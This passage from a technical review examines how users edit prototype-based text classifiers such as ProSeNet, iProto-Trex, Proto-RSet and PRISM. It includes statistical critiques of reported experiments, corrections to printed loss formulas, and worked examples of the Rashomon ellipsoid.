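Fine-tuning makes little difference to an edit when the training labels agree with the user. But if a user adds "you get what you pay for" as a complaint, and 70 of the 100 training reviews closest to it are positive, fine-tuning will probably give the prototype more weight for "positive" than for "negative", the opposite of what the user meant. This is a useful safeguard if the user has misjudged how customers use the phrase, but if the user was trying to correct a fault in the labels, the model relearns that fault from the same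 data.

One remedy is to fix the weights as well. The software could hold the prototype's weight for "positive" at zero and keep its weight for "negative" at 2 or more. If the encoder is trainable, however, training can still weaken the edit by moving positive reviews away from the prototype. A positive review receives about 1.6 units of unwanted negative evidence at a distance of 0.5 from the prototype, but only 0.04 at a distance of 2. The prototype would then have the text and weight the user chose, but the positive reviews it was meant to affect would no longer be near it. An editor would have to check the weights and the number of inputs near the prototype, both of which ProtoSteer displays.

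### The Yelp experiment

The main evidence on whether this procedure works is a two-round experiment that Ming and colleagues ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They used the Yelp model with 80 effective prototypes. For each question, workers read a review and chose which of three prototypes expressed the most similar sentiment, or answered "none of the above". One of the three was the prototype that the model scored as most similar to the review, and the other two were chosen at random from the rest.

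The researchers wrote 70 questions and collected 20 responses to each. They excluded workers who failed more than one quality check, along with responses that matched the most popular answers less than half the time. This left an average of 12.5 responses per question. They treated the most popular answer as correct and scored both the model and the individual workers against it.

The researchers then used the results to edit the model. For each question where the model's choice differed from the crowd's, they examined the model's prototype and its neighbors and applied their delete-or-replace rule. They revised 13 prototypes and removed 5, almost a quarter of the effective ones. After fine-tuning, they repeated the crowd experiment.

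Test accuracy rose by 0.1%, which Ming and colleagues treat as no change. The model's agreement with the crowd rose from 61.8% to 68.2%, and individual workers' agreement with the crowd rose from 66.7% to 69.8%. The patent calls the increase in the model's agreement significant. It says human knowledge "may not necessarily increase the model's performance", but argues that it can make the model easier to interpret.

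The accuracy result is encouraging, though limited. The researchers changed 18 prototypes with no net loss of accuracy on a test set of roughly 21,000 reviews, where 0.1% is about 21 reviews. The first round of the crowd experiment is also informative, because a model choosing at random among the three prototypes would match the crowd about a third of the time, and this one matched it almost as often as an individual worker did. However, the questions were fairly easy, because a random prototype often expresses the opposite sentiment to the review.

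### Is the rise in agreement real?

The case for an improvement depends on the rise of 6.4 points, and the experiment is too small to establish it. The crowd chose "none of the above" for 13.1% of the questions, which leaves about 61 of the 70. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion p measured on N questions:

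SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

With 61 questions, the standard error is 6.2 points for the first round and 6.0 for the second. For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √(6.2² + 6.0²), or 8.6 points. The observed rise is only about three quarters of that. A 95% interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 23, so the data are compatible with no improvement. The true uncertainty is probably a little larger. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

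If both rounds used the same questions, a paired test would be more sensitive because it uses only the questions where the outcome changed, but the rise still wouldn't be statistically significant. A rise of 6.4 points on 61 questions is about four questions. In the most favorable case, the model gained exactly four and lost none. If edits had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would go the same way one time in eight, which is above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty.

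The model gives only one answer per question, so having more workers vote makes the crowd's answer more reliable but doesn't test the model on more reviews. Counting every worker's response as a separate observation, roughly 760 on those questions in each round, would wrongly make the rise look significant. The smaller rise in the workers' own agreement, 3.1 points, isn't significant even when counted this way.

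A test of this size would have an 80% chance of finding a significant result only if true agreement rose from 62% to about 84%. Detecting a true rise of 6.4 points with the same reliability would take about 870 questions per round. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, concluded that the most typical design for human rating studies in language research is also too small to detect the modest differences between models that researchers often study. They also warn that small studies tend to exaggerate the size of the significant differences they find. Ming and colleagues could have improved their test at the same cost by asking more questions and assigning fewer workers to each.

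Even a larger sample would leave the cause of the rise uncertain. The workers also agreed with each other more, which could mean that the revised prototypes were clearer or that the second set of questions was easier. Fine-tuning the model for longer without any edits might also have had some effect, but the experiment didn't test this. Reporting results for the revised prototypes separately would help. If the questions were spread evenly over the remaining prototypes, the model's answer would have been a revised prototype in only about 11 of the 61 second-round questions. The other 50 or so would mostly have measured side effects of retraining.

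Excluding "none of the above" answers also makes the model look better, because workers who choose that answer are saying that the model's best match isn't a good one. Counting these questions as failures would lower an agreement of 61.8% to about 54%.

The crowd experiment mainly measures the quality of explanations. It tests whether people and the model pick the same prototype as most similar to a review, and this agreement can improve without any prediction changing. Neither this agreement nor test accuracy shows how many predictions the 18 edits changed.

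### Other readers and longer reviews

Hong and colleagues later ran a similar matching test with 111 people, 42 of whom described themselves as non-technical. They wrote ten questions for ProSeNet and ten for ProtoryNet, using Yelp reviews. People agreed with ProSeNet's choice of prototype significantly less often than with ProtoryNet's, whether or not they had a technical background. ProtoryNet is the researchers' own system, and ten questions per system cover only a small sample of reviews, even with 111 participants. Still, the result suggests that readers find it easier to match single sentences than whole reviews.

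They also tested a skill that editors need by showing participants three wrong predictions and asking them to point out the prototype that didn't fit. Participants generally did better with ProtoryNet, which the researchers attribute to its shorter prototypes, although the difference wasn't significant for non-technical participants. With ProSeNet, technical knowledge made no significant difference, which is mildly encouraging for domain experts without training in machine learning.

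Length matters for the Yelp experiment too, because Ming and colleagues used only reviews of up to about 25 words. In the Yelp data that Hong and colleagues collected, fewer than 9% of reviews were that short. ProSeNet was almost as accurate on the longer reviews (93.1%) as on the short ones (94.3%), but its explanations may be worse for longer reviews. A long review might complain about the wait, praise the food and then complain about the bill, and an editor would have to decide whether a prototype that mixes praise and complaints differently is a good match.

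## Editing prototypes with the encoder frozen

Fine-tuning ProSeNet can move every vector in the model, including those of inputs that have nothing to do with the edit. iProto-Trex, the interactive version of Proto-Trex, avoids this by leaving the encoder alone. Schramowski, Friedrich and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Generating Explanations for Transformer-based Language Models*, take their vectors from a transformer that was already trained on large amounts of text, and train only the prototypes and the output weights. (Friedrich and colleagues are the same four researchers, who published a three-page version in 2022.)

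With the encoder frozen, a review has the same vector before and after any edit, so the software can compute it once and store it. The review's similarity to each unedited prototype also stays the same. If its prediction changes after a prototype is replaced, the cause must be either its similarity to the new prototype or a change in the output weights. A model with ten prototypes and two classes has only 20 output weights.

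The drawback is that editing a prototype can't change how the encoder represents text. If the transformer gives sarcastic praise nearly the same vector as sincere praise, no prototype the user types will separate the two well.

### Edits for confident and unsure users

Schramowski and colleagues group the interactions by how sure the user is. A user who knows what should be on the list can remove, add or replace a prototype. They might remove one when two prototypes cover the same complaint, or when the rest of the list covers everything important. They might add one if they are content with the existing prototypes but think something is missing, and replace one if they dislike it and have a better text in mind. After any of these edits, the software refits the output weights.

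A user who dislikes a prototype but has no better text to replace it with can retrain the prototype instead. The user freezes the prototypes worth keeping and either re-initializes or fine-tunes the other one. Re-initializing discards the prototype's vector and learns a new one. Fine-tuning starts from the current vector, so it suits a prototype that is nearly right. In iProto-Trex, fine-tuning changes only the prototype's vector, while in ProSeNet it retrains the encoder.

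In both options, the training loss determines the new text, and it rewards accuracy and a well-spread set of prototypes but not clear writing. A study of ECGs suggests that accuracy and clarity can conflict. Song and colleagues ran a blinded comparison of prototypes from two models, using only cases that both models had classified correctly. People rated the prototypes that ProtoSSL had learned from unlabelled recordings higher than those of a model trained end to end on the diagnoses, although the second model was more accurate. A retrained text prototype could likewise help the classifier and still be a poor example to show people.

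The last option for an unsure user is pruning, which shortens a prototype's text. In the experiments, the software cut everything after the second sentence or the first fifteen tokens (words or parts of words). To limit changes in meaning, iProto-Trex compares the vectors of the short and original versions and by default requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Users can change this threshold, but the researchers class this as an interaction for confident users. Two of the ten Yelp prototypes kept their full text because a cut would have altered the sentiment too much. Several others stop mid-sentence, including one that ends "Jose was horrible and is".

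A threshold of 0.8 is loose, since it allows an angle of up to 37° between the two vectors. A review that scored 0.90 with the original prototype could score anywhere from 0.46 to 0.98 with a shortened version that barely meets the threshold.

Pruning can therefore change which prototypes contribute most to a prediction, as well as the text displayed. One of the paper's example reviews praises a restaurant's food and service. Before pruning, the prototype that contributed the most positive evidence (4.20) began "Oliver Rocks!" and mentioned neither food nor service. After pruning and retraining, that prototype was no longer among the top four, the smallest of which contributed 0.52. The new explanation is easier to follow because the top prototypes are about food and service. But a user who asked only for shorter texts might not expect the main reason for a prediction to change.

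### Soft replacement

A user who is unsure about a replacement can use iProto-Trex's soft replacement, which takes a suggested sentence and a certainty value c between 0 and 1. The software encodes the sentence as p_new and pulls the old prototype, p_old, toward it during training instead of swapping the two. As the researchers describe it, the pull stops once the similarity reaches c. A value of 0.5 allows an angle of up to 60° between the vectors, 0.9 allows about 26°, and 1 allows none.

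The paper prints this as an extra term in the training loss:

L_interact = λ₆ max over p_old of ( max(sim(p_old, p_new), c) )

Here sim is the similarity between the two vectors, and λ₆ sets the strength of the term. Of the values the researchers tried for λ₆, 0.5 worked best.

Minimizing this term doesn't produce the pull they describe. Suppose the old prototype and the suggested sentence have a similarity of 0.6. With c = 0.5, the term is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and training can reduce it only by lowering the similarity to 0.5, which moves the prototype away from the user's sentence. With c = 0.9, the term is 0.45 at every similarity up to 0.9, so it has no effect. Treating the outer "max" as an instruction to maximize doesn't fix this, because the term is still flat below c. A version that fits the description is

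L_interact = −λ₆ min(sim(p_old, p_new), c)

With c = 0.9, this falls from −0.30 to −0.45 as the similarity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and it falls no further if the similarity keeps rising.

The published results suggest that the experiments used something like the corrected version. Under the printed version, c = 0.5 should have pushed the prototype away from the suggestion, and c = 0.9 should have had little or no effect. Instead, c = 0.5 gave the same text as fine-tuning the prototype with no suggestion, and c = 0.9 gave a different text. The instructions for the released code (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2022, *Interactively Generating Explanations for Transformer Language Models*) explain how to select an interaction but don't state the loss, so anyone who reuses the method should check this term in the code.

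The rule for the output weights has a similar problem. The paper says it clamps them with min(w, 0) to avoid negative reasoning, meaning evidence that counts against a class. But min(w, 0) sets every positive weight to zero and keeps the negative ones, while max(w, 0) would serve the stated purpose. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper's examples include weights of 8.07 and 6.95, which the printed rule would have set to zero.

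The change from distances to similarities also seems to have introduced an error in the clustering term of the main loss. ProtoPNet's version pulls each input toward the nearest prototype of its class. The printed formula in iProto-Trex takes a minimum where a similarity needs a maximum, so it selects the least similar prototype instead. None of this casts much doubt on the reported accuracy, but someone who rebuilt the system from the formulas alone would get a different system.

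### One complaint, edited in nine ways

The main test applied these interactions to a single negative prototype in a model that classifies Yelp reviews. The model had an SBERT encoder and ten prototypes, and the reviews were at most 40 tokens long. The original prototype was a rambling complaint about customer service and safety. When an interaction required a new text, the researchers used "They offer a bad service." The accuracies are balanced, meaning that each is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative reviews.

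| Interaction | Balanced accuracy (%) | Text of the prototype afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.64 | Original complaint |
| Plain retraining, no edit | 93.64 | Original complaint |
| Prune | 93.64 | Original, cut off in its second sentence |
| Remove | 93.61 | None |
| Add | 93.79 | Original, plus the researchers' sentence as an extra prototype |
| Replace | 93.78 | The researchers' sentence |
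| Re-initialize | 93.80 | Longer complaint about a delivery service |
| Fine-tune the prototype | 93.81 | Same delivery complaint |
| Soft replacement, c = 0.5 | 93.81 | Same delivery complaint |
| Soft replacement, c = 0.9 | 93.79 | Complaint about food, service and cheesy entertainment |
| Soft replacement, c = 1.0 | 93.79 | The researchers' sentence |

Plain retraining is a useful control that the ProSeNet experiment lacked. It trained the output weights for as many extra rounds as the edited models received, and accuracy didn't change. The small gains from adding and replacing therefore don't come from longer training of the output weights. The control is less suitable for re-initializing, fine-tuning and soft replacement, which also train the prototype's vector. The accuracies in the table span 0.20 points, and the unedited system's accuracy varied by ±0.16 over five runs, so the results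 are too close to tell which interaction is best.

Schramowski and colleagues describe the prototype in the removal row as influential because it contributed a lot of evidence to predictions, yet removing it and refitting lowered performance by only 0.03 points. Their models assign the same number of prototypes to each class, so four negative prototypes remained, and refitting could raise their weights to compensate.

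This makes the test easy for a replacement to pass. If the classifier hardly needs the prototype, almost any sentence can take its place without lowering accuracy. A sentence about parking might have done as well, because refitting could have given it a weight near zero. A harder test would start with a prototype whose removal lowers accuracy and measure how much of the loss a replacement recovers.

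Re-initializing the prototype and fine-tuning it also ended with the same text, which the researchers judged still too long to be a good explanation. Training produced a slightly more accurate vector for this prototype but didn't solve the problem the user was supposed to have noticed.

The researchers found similar results when they compared edited and unedited models on Yelp reviews, film reviews and toxic comments, with both SBERT and GPT-2 as the encoder. Changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.37. The researchers say users may be able to improve performance through interaction, but in most of these comparisons the change is no larger than the variation between runs.

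### Why a certainty of 0.5 had no effect

At c = 0.5, the user's sentence didn't appear, and the result matched fine-tuning in both text and accuracy. The researchers say this is because any two clearly negative prototypes in this model already have a similarity above 0.5. The old prototype had therefore met the target before training began, so training didn't pull it toward the user's sentence. They describe this as the model balancing the user's certainty against its own performance, but there was nothing to balance because the suggestion had no influence at this setting.

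At c = 0.9, the target was high enough to move the prototype to a different review. The prototype still didn't show the user's sentence, "They offer a bad service", probably because the software displays each prototype as the nearest training review. At c = 1.0, the researchers swapped in the sentence itself, so this setting is the same as an ordinary replacement. That fits the almost identical accuracies, 93.79% and 93.78%.

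"Certainty" is therefore a misleading name for c. A user who is 70% sure of a suggestion might reasonably enter 0.7, but the effect depends on how closely the encoder groups similar texts. If negative reviews typically have a similarity of 0.75 with each other, entering 0.7 has no effect. If their typical similarity is 0.3, then 0.7 is a high target, and the prototype may not reach it because other terms in the loss can outweigh this one.

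A better interface would show the current similarity between the prototype and the suggestion and let the user choose a target between that value and 1. It could also list the training reviews nearest to a few points between the prototype and the suggestion, since the user will end up reading one of those reviews.

### Whose edits these were

The user in this experiment is hypothetical, since the researchers themselves chose the prototype, decided what was wrong with it and wrote the replacement. Their comparison shows that a classifier can keep its accuracy while its explanation changes to a text that someone prefers. It doesn't show that people outside the team would make good edits, or that readers would find the new explanations more helpful.

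Friedrich and colleagues say that their method lets "users of any knowledge" give feedback, but the released software isn't ready for that. The user has to choose an interaction with a command-line option and specify the prototype to edit by changing the program's main file. A mechanic who could use ProtoSteer's screens would probably need a programmer's help with this software.

The experiment also covers only whole-review prototypes. Proto-Trex can instead use four-token prototypes, and with GPT-2 this version was more accurate on Yelp (95.32%, against 93.59% for SBERT). The researchers also tested edits to this version, but they chose whole reviews for the detailed comparison because these are more coherent.

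### The cost of projection

iProto-Trex has to display its prototypes as text, and the projection that makes this possible can be expensive. With the CLIP text encoder, a Yelp classifier without prototypes was 93.78% accurate. Adding a prototype layer lowered this slightly, to 93.41%. Projecting the prototypes onto real reviews lowered it to 87.16%. On film reviews, projection cut CLIP's accuracy from 73.62% to 63.52%.

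These losses remain even though the software retrains the output weights after projection. On Yelp, the variation between CLIP's runs also rose from ±0.08 to ±1.56 points. Accuracy seems to depend a good deal on which reviews the prototypes are projected onto.

This is a risk for anyone who writes their own prototypes. Projection picks the nearest suitable text, but a user's sentence could be much farther from the learned vector. With a frozen encoder, only the output weights can adapt to it. Replacing one prototype in ten may do little harm, but rewriting most of them would be at least as drastic a change as projection, and possibly a more harmful one.

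The Yelp comparison can't reveal this risk because it used SBERT on Yelp, which had the smallest loss from projection of the six combinations measured (two encoders on three datasets). CLIP lost at least 6 points on every dataset. Repeating the edits with CLIP, or on the toxic comments, would be more informative.

The result there wouldn't necessarily be bad, though. In a model that uses projection, the user's sentence replaces a vector that projection has already moved from its best position. If projection happened to move that vector to a poor review, a well-chosen sentence could raise accuracy.

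Some newer systems don't use projection. PRISM, a family of prototype language models, relies on its training loss to keep each prototype near real pieces of text. Ley and colleagues argue that a single example is a poor stand-in for a prototype in a language model, because each training passage has only one next word and a prototype should represent a range of plausible ones. Even without projection, the average similarity between prototypes and their nearest training contexts was roughly 0.94 to 1.00. Skipping projection avoids its drawbacks, but an editor then has to judge each prototype by a group of neighboring passages, since no single text corresponds exactly to its vector.

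### Text classifiers since 2025

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Yelp comparison with a newer text classifier. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly changed what prototypes represent and how models learn them, which also changes what an edit would do.

ProtoSurE (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025, *Learning to Explain*) is the closest in design to iProto-Trex. It splits a text into sentences, compares each sentence with the prototypes by cosine similarity, and adds up the results. In the paper's hotel review example, a sentence about helpful staff has a similarity of 0.88 with a service prototype whose weight is 0.80, which gives 0.70 units of positive evidence. A complaint about breakfast in the same review would get its own match. Matching each sentence separately could help with long reviews that mix praise and criticism, which are hard to match with a single prototype.

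However, ProtoSurE is a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate a large language model so that people can understand the larger one. On average it gives the same answer as the language model for about 90% of texts. Editing its prototypes would change the surrogate but not the language model. Correcting a real fault this way could make the explanation less accurate, because the language model would still have the fault. Wei and colleagues also label each prototype with the nearest training sentence without moving the prototype's vector, so the label is only approximate.

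*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) explains predictions with even smaller units, parts of sentences. *ProtoSiTex* (2025) also uses units smaller than a sentence, for texts that can have several labels at once. It passes information from the prototypes through another neural network before assigning labels, so a user couldn't read or set one weight for each prototype and label. Refitting after an edit would also no longer be a simple logistic regression, as it is in iProto-Trex.

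*MD-ProTector* (2026) presents a detector of text written by language models, with one bank of prototypes for human writing and another for machine writing, both trained together with the encoder. One could edit the detector by adding a sample from a newly released language model as a prototype. The sample might need further training before it detected much beyond close copies of itself, because training arranges each prototype according to the texts associated with it, and the new sample wouldn't have gone through that process.

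*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) describes an image system in which people can add or remove prototypes and relabel the concepts that a prototype stands for. Relabelling would also be useful for text. In iProto-Trex, users can choose which sentence to store, but refitting can give that sentence whatever weight the training labels support. Relabelling would let them also state what the sentence means.

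The closest recent language-model study of edits by domain experts is *IDEA* (2026), though it doesn't involve prototypes. Its system bases each decision on named factors with numerical weights. Experts looked at 100 cases that the system had got wrong, and either set the weights of irrelevant factors to zero or added missing factors. Their edits corrected 38 of the errors. Equivalent feedback, given as written instructions to a language model that reasons step by step, corrected 12.

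This supports the idea of letting people change a component directly instead of describing the change in words. The experiment also measures changed predictions, which the Yelp comparison does not. But all 100 cases were initially errors, so it could count only corrections. The same edits may have made some correct predictions wrong, and finding those would require a sample of cases that were correct before the edits.

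## Editing without retraining the network

iProto-Trex refits the output weights after an edit and gives the user one new set. It doesn't show which other sets would fit the data about as well, or whether the edit conflicts with the data so badly that no good set exists. Proto-RSet, which Donnelly and colleagues developed for image classifiers, addresses both problems by describing all the good sets of output weights before any edit. Each edit then narrows these to the sets that satisfy the user's request. PRISM, the prototype language model, changes how much selected prototypes count during text generation, without refitting or changing any stored number.

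### The set of good output weights

The Rashomon set is the set of models that fit a dataset nearly as well as the best one. This set is far too complicated to compute for a whole neural network, so Proto-RSet keeps the encoder and prototypes of an ordinary trained model fixed and considers only the output weights. In most of the experiments, a choice of weights belongs to the Rashomon set if its training loss is at most 10% above the lowest possible value. The loss is the cross-entropy plus a small penalty on large weights.

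As a function of the output weights alone, this loss is a smooth bowl with a single lowest point, w*. Near the bottom, the bowl is approximately quadratic:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from w*. The formula has no first-derivative term because the slope is zero at the lowest point. If θ is the highest loss the user will accept, the good weights are those for which

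½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − loss(w*)

These weights fill an ellipsoid centered on w*. The ellipsoid is long in the directions where the loss rises slowly. If two prototypes score highly on the same inputs, it is long in the direction that moves weight from one to the other, because that hardly changes the totals.

H can be very large for an image classifier. A model of 200 bird species with ten prototypes each has 2,000 prototypes and 400,000 output weights, so H has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues put the storage at 5.12 terabytes, but they appear to have counted bits. At four bytes per entry, H would take 640 gigabytes, which is still far too much for an interactive tool. They shrink H to about 16 megabytes by letting each prototype count only toward its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights. iProto-Trex has 20 output weights, so its H would have 400 entries even without this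 restriction.

### Removing one of two similar prototypes

To remove a prototype, Proto-RSet requires that prototype's weight to be zero. The weights that meet this condition form a flat slice, and the software calculates where the slice cuts the ellipsoid. The cross-section is a smaller ellipsoid, which the user can cut again to remove another prototype. If the slice misses the ellipsoid, the software reports that removing the prototype would exceed the loss limit.

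Suppose a classifier has two prototypes for complaints, with optimal weights of 2 and 1. The limit allows the loss to rise by 0.1, and the Hessian is

H = 0.1 × [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Cutting the first weight from 2 to 0 and leaving the second alone raises the loss by ½ × 0.1 × 2² = 0.2. That is twice the limit, so this version of the edit fails. But the second weight can change too. If it rises from 1 to 2.6, the increase in loss is

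0.05 × [(−2)² + 1.6² + 2 × 0.8 × (−2) × 1.6] = 0.072

This is within the limit, so the user can remove the first prototype. The last term in the brackets is negative and cancels most of the other two. It comes from the 0.8 in the Hessian, which reflects how much the two prototypes overlap. If the 0.8 were 0, changing the second weight could only raise the loss further, and the removal would raise it by at least 0.2. For an overlap of c, the smallest possible increase is 0.2 × (1 − c²), which is within the limit once c is above about 0.71.

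After the removal, a second weight of 2.6 gives the lowest loss, but any value between about 1.85 and 3.35 also stays within the limit. A refit would show the user only one of the many values that could compensate for the removal.

Performance would fall by only 0.018 if the second prototype were removed instead of the first, but by 0.41 if both were removed, because neither would be left to take over from the other. An editor can therefore remove either prototype but not both, and whichever one remains will look essential. A prototype that has to stay isn't necessarily better than the ones already deleted.

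The smallest possible increase in loss from removing prototype j is wⱼ² / (2(H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ), where wⱼ is the prototype's optimal weight and H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Software could calculate this for every prototype at once and add it as a column to a list like ProtoSteer's. Users would then know which prototypes they could delete with little increase in loss before trying any deletions.

Proto-RSet can also require a weight to be at least some value α, which is useful when an expert knows that a prototype captures something important. In the example, requiring the second weight to be at least 2 raises the loss by 0.018 and lowers the first weight to 1.2. Requiring at least 4 would raise the loss by 0.162, which is over the limit. A minimum cuts off part of the ellipsoid, and the rest is no longer an ellipsoid, so later removals are harder to calculate. Proto-RSet therefore handles removals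 first. It then finds the weights with the lowest loss that meet all the minimums, and checks whether they are inside the ellipsoid.

### What to do when the software refuses

Donnelly and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorts pictures of skin lesions into seven categories. They judged that ten of its 21 prototypes either focused on something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. According to Proto-RSet, they couldn't remove the tenth.

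To test whether the warning was justified, they deleted that prototype from the original model by hand, recomputed the set of good weights, and repeated the other removals. Accuracy fell to 57.9%, which showed that the classifier depended on the prototype even though it looked like a fault. An ordinary refit would have carried out the deletion, and the user would have learned of the drop only by checking the accuracy afterwards.

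A user in this position can ask for more prototypes. Proto-RSet picks random patches from the training images, adds their vectors to the prototype layer, recomputes the ellipsoid and reapplies all the user's earlier requests. In the skin-lesion model, the researchers added 25 candidates and found that nine focused mainly on the background. They then removed those nine and all ten of the original targets. The resulting model had 27 prototypes and the same test accuracy as the original.

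This is practical, but the user has to inspect every new candidate, because more than a third of them had one of the faults the researchers were trying to remove. With text, the candidates could be random training sentences, which wouldn't need projection because each would already correspond to a real text.

### Speed and accuracy

The main benchmark covered 18 image classifiers, made by combining six encoder designs with three datasets of birds, cars and dogs. Donnelly and colleagues spent 72 hours of graphics-processor time tuning each reference model, after which computing its ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes. They then removed up to 100 random prototypes one at a time and compared Proto-RSet with four alternatives:

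- Naive removal sets the prototype's output weights to zero and changes nothing else.
- Naive removal with retraining also retrains the output weights, with a penalty on those of the removed prototypes.
- Hard removal deletes the prototype and refits all the other output weights.
- ProtoPDebug retrains the network with an extra loss term that discourages unwanted prototypes.

Proto-RSet kept test accuracy steady or improved it slightly in all 18 settings, and each removal took at most a few seconds. Only naive removal without retraining was faster, but it lowered accuracy substantially. ProtoPDebug was so slow that the researchers ran it at only a few points in the sequence. In their user study, the same removals took an average of 2.1 minutes of computation with Proto-RSet and 93.7 minutes with ProtoPDebug.

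The main text of the paper lists hard removal as the only alternative that kept its accuracy, but the caption of the accuracy chart lists naive removal with retraining instead. The discrepancy matters because hard removal is the refitting that iProto-Trex uses. If the main text is right, Proto-RSet is no more accurate than an ordinary refit, and its advantages are speed and the warning. Naive removal with retraining also left some removed prototypes influencing predictions, because it penalizes their weights without fixing them at zero.

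Removing 100 prototypes is also a milder test than it sounds. The bird models had 8 to 16 prototypes for each of 200 species, so 100 was at most about 6% of the total, and most of the removed prototypes belonged to species that still had several others. Deleting just one prototype from a text classifier with ten removes a tenth of them. In similar tests of the minimum-weight feature, Proto-RSet kept accuracy steady while requiring up to 100 random prototypes to have at least an average weight. Imposing the same weights naively reduced accuracy dramatically, with or without retraining.

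### What the guarantee covers

Donnelly and colleagues describe their method as guaranteeing performance with respect to the training set, but the guarantee applies to the quadratic approximation of the training loss, which can underestimate how much a large edit raises the loss. For example, if a two-class model correctly classifies a review with 4 units of net evidence, the loss on that review is 0.02. Removing all 4 units raises the loss to 0.69, but a quadratic fitted at the starting point predicts only 0.23. The loss curve is nearly flat at the starting point because the model assigns the correct class a high probability, so the quadratic underestimates how steeply the loss rises as evidence is removed.

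The idea of using an ellipsoid came from *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which dealt with simpler models for tabular data. Its method starts with the Hessian's ellipsoid, draws sample models from it, calculates their true losses, and adjusts the ellipsoid until almost none exceed the limit. Proto-RSet omits this adjustment. A faster safeguard would be to calculate the true training loss after each edit, which takes very little time when the software has already stored the similarity scores.

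Even an exact limit on the loss would limit only the average. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.20 over 10,000 training reviews. A 10% increase allows the total loss to rise by 200. Lowering the probability of a review's correct class from 90% to 10% adds about 2.2 to the total. An edit could therefore reverse about 90 predictions, possibly all for reviews of the same restaurant, and stay within the limit if the other reviews' losses stayed the same.

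The limit also doesn't directly cover new data. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on how much the set of good models depends on the training examples. The researchers computed the sets for decision trees on four datasets, modified between 0.25% and 6% of the examples, and computed the sets again. With the same tolerance, some of the original models were no longer good enough, and the overlap between the old and new sets shrank as more examples were modified. All the original models stayed in the set when the researchers raised the tolerance by twice the fraction of modified examples. Decision trees are very different from prototype classifiers, but the result suggests that an edit near the edge of the ellipsoid is riskier than one near the center. A tool could show users how much of the allowed increase each edit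 has used.

### Would it work for text?

The calculation doesn't depend on images. Once the encoder and prototypes are fixed, each input is represented by a list of similarity scores, and the ellipsoid describes the weights that multiply them. Donnelly and colleagues say the method applies to any classifier whose output is a softmax over a linear layer of prototype similarities. ProSeNet and iProto-Trex both have this kind of output layer, but there doesn't seem to be a published test of the method on a text classifier.

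ProSeNet doesn't allow negative weights, and its sparsity penalty has a sharp corner at zero, so the slope of its loss at the optimum may not be zero. The quadratic formula assumes that it is. The simplest solution would be to refit the weights with Proto-RSet's smooth loss first, then require every weight to be at least zero. A ProSeNet prototype can count toward several classes, so removing it means setting its weight for every class to zero.

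Speed would be less of an advantage, since refitting 20 weights on stored similarity scores is already quick. A designer could also get a more exact warning by refitting after a deletion and comparing the new training loss with the limit. For a small text classifier, the range of weights that the data allow would be more useful.

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, show another use for that range. Their system suggests changes that would get a rejected loan applicant approved, even if the bank later replaced its model with an equally good one. They apply the same kind of ellipsoid to the last layer of a network with everything before it frozen, which supports the idea that the algebra carries over to other encoders, though they tested it on tabular data. They also derive the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid can give an input. For a review with similarity scores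 a, and an allowed loss increase of ε, it is

w*ᵀa − √(2ε aᵀH⁻¹a)

Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the highest score. This example uses the same two complaint prototypes, with ε = 0.1, and assumes that the model classifies a review as negative when its total is above zero. A review with similarity scores of 0.7 and 0.3 has a total of 1.7, and the permitted models give it between about 0.5 and 2.9, so all of them classify it as negative. A review with scores of 0.7 and 0 has a total of 1.4, but the permitted models give it between about −0.2 and 3.1, so some permitted edits would change its class. An editor could use this formula to list the reviews at risk before making any edit. The list would be only as accurate as the quadratic approximation, but it would cover reviews the editor had never thought to check.

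### How PRISM uses prototypes

PRISM applies prototypes to a much larger problem, choosing the next token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Giving each of its 16,384 prototypes an output weight for every token would require over 800 million weights. Ley and colleagues avoid this by placing the prototypes just before the model's ordinary output layer, which adds only 26 million parameters to a model with about 1.6 billion.

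At each position, the transformer produces a vector z that summarizes the text so far. PRISM calculates the cosine similarity between z and every prototype, sets negative values to zero, and keeps the highest few (32 in the largest model). Multiplying each of these prototypes by its similarity aᵢ and adding them up gives an approximation of z. PRISM keeps the remainder as a separate vector r, called the residual. The output layer U then converts everything into a score for each token:

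scores = Uz = a₁(Up₁) + a₂(Up₂) + … + Ur

The term Upᵢ is a fixed list of scores that shows which tokens prototype i favors. For example, one prototype responds to phrases such as "aims to build a sense of" and favors "purpose", "belonging" and "ownership". A prototype's contribution to any prediction is its list multiplied by its current similarity.

The residual is the part of z that the prototypes don't account for, so the prototypes' contributions and the residual always add up to z. If someone deleted a prototype and let PRISM recalculate the residual, the residual would absorb the prototype's contribution and the next-token scores wouldn't change. Ley and colleagues therefore hold the residual constant when they remove or amplify a prototype.

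The residual also limits how much control the prototypes give. In a small PRISM model trained on children's stories, removing the residual raised the cross-entropy from 1.25 to about 1.89, while removing the prototypes raised it by about 8. The model therefore relied mostly on the prototypes, but the residual carried useful information that an editor couldn't inspect or change through them. Removing the residual raised the cross-entropy by 0.95 with 8 active prototypes and by 0.20 with 64. Using fewer prototypes makes each prediction easier to read but more dependent on the residual.

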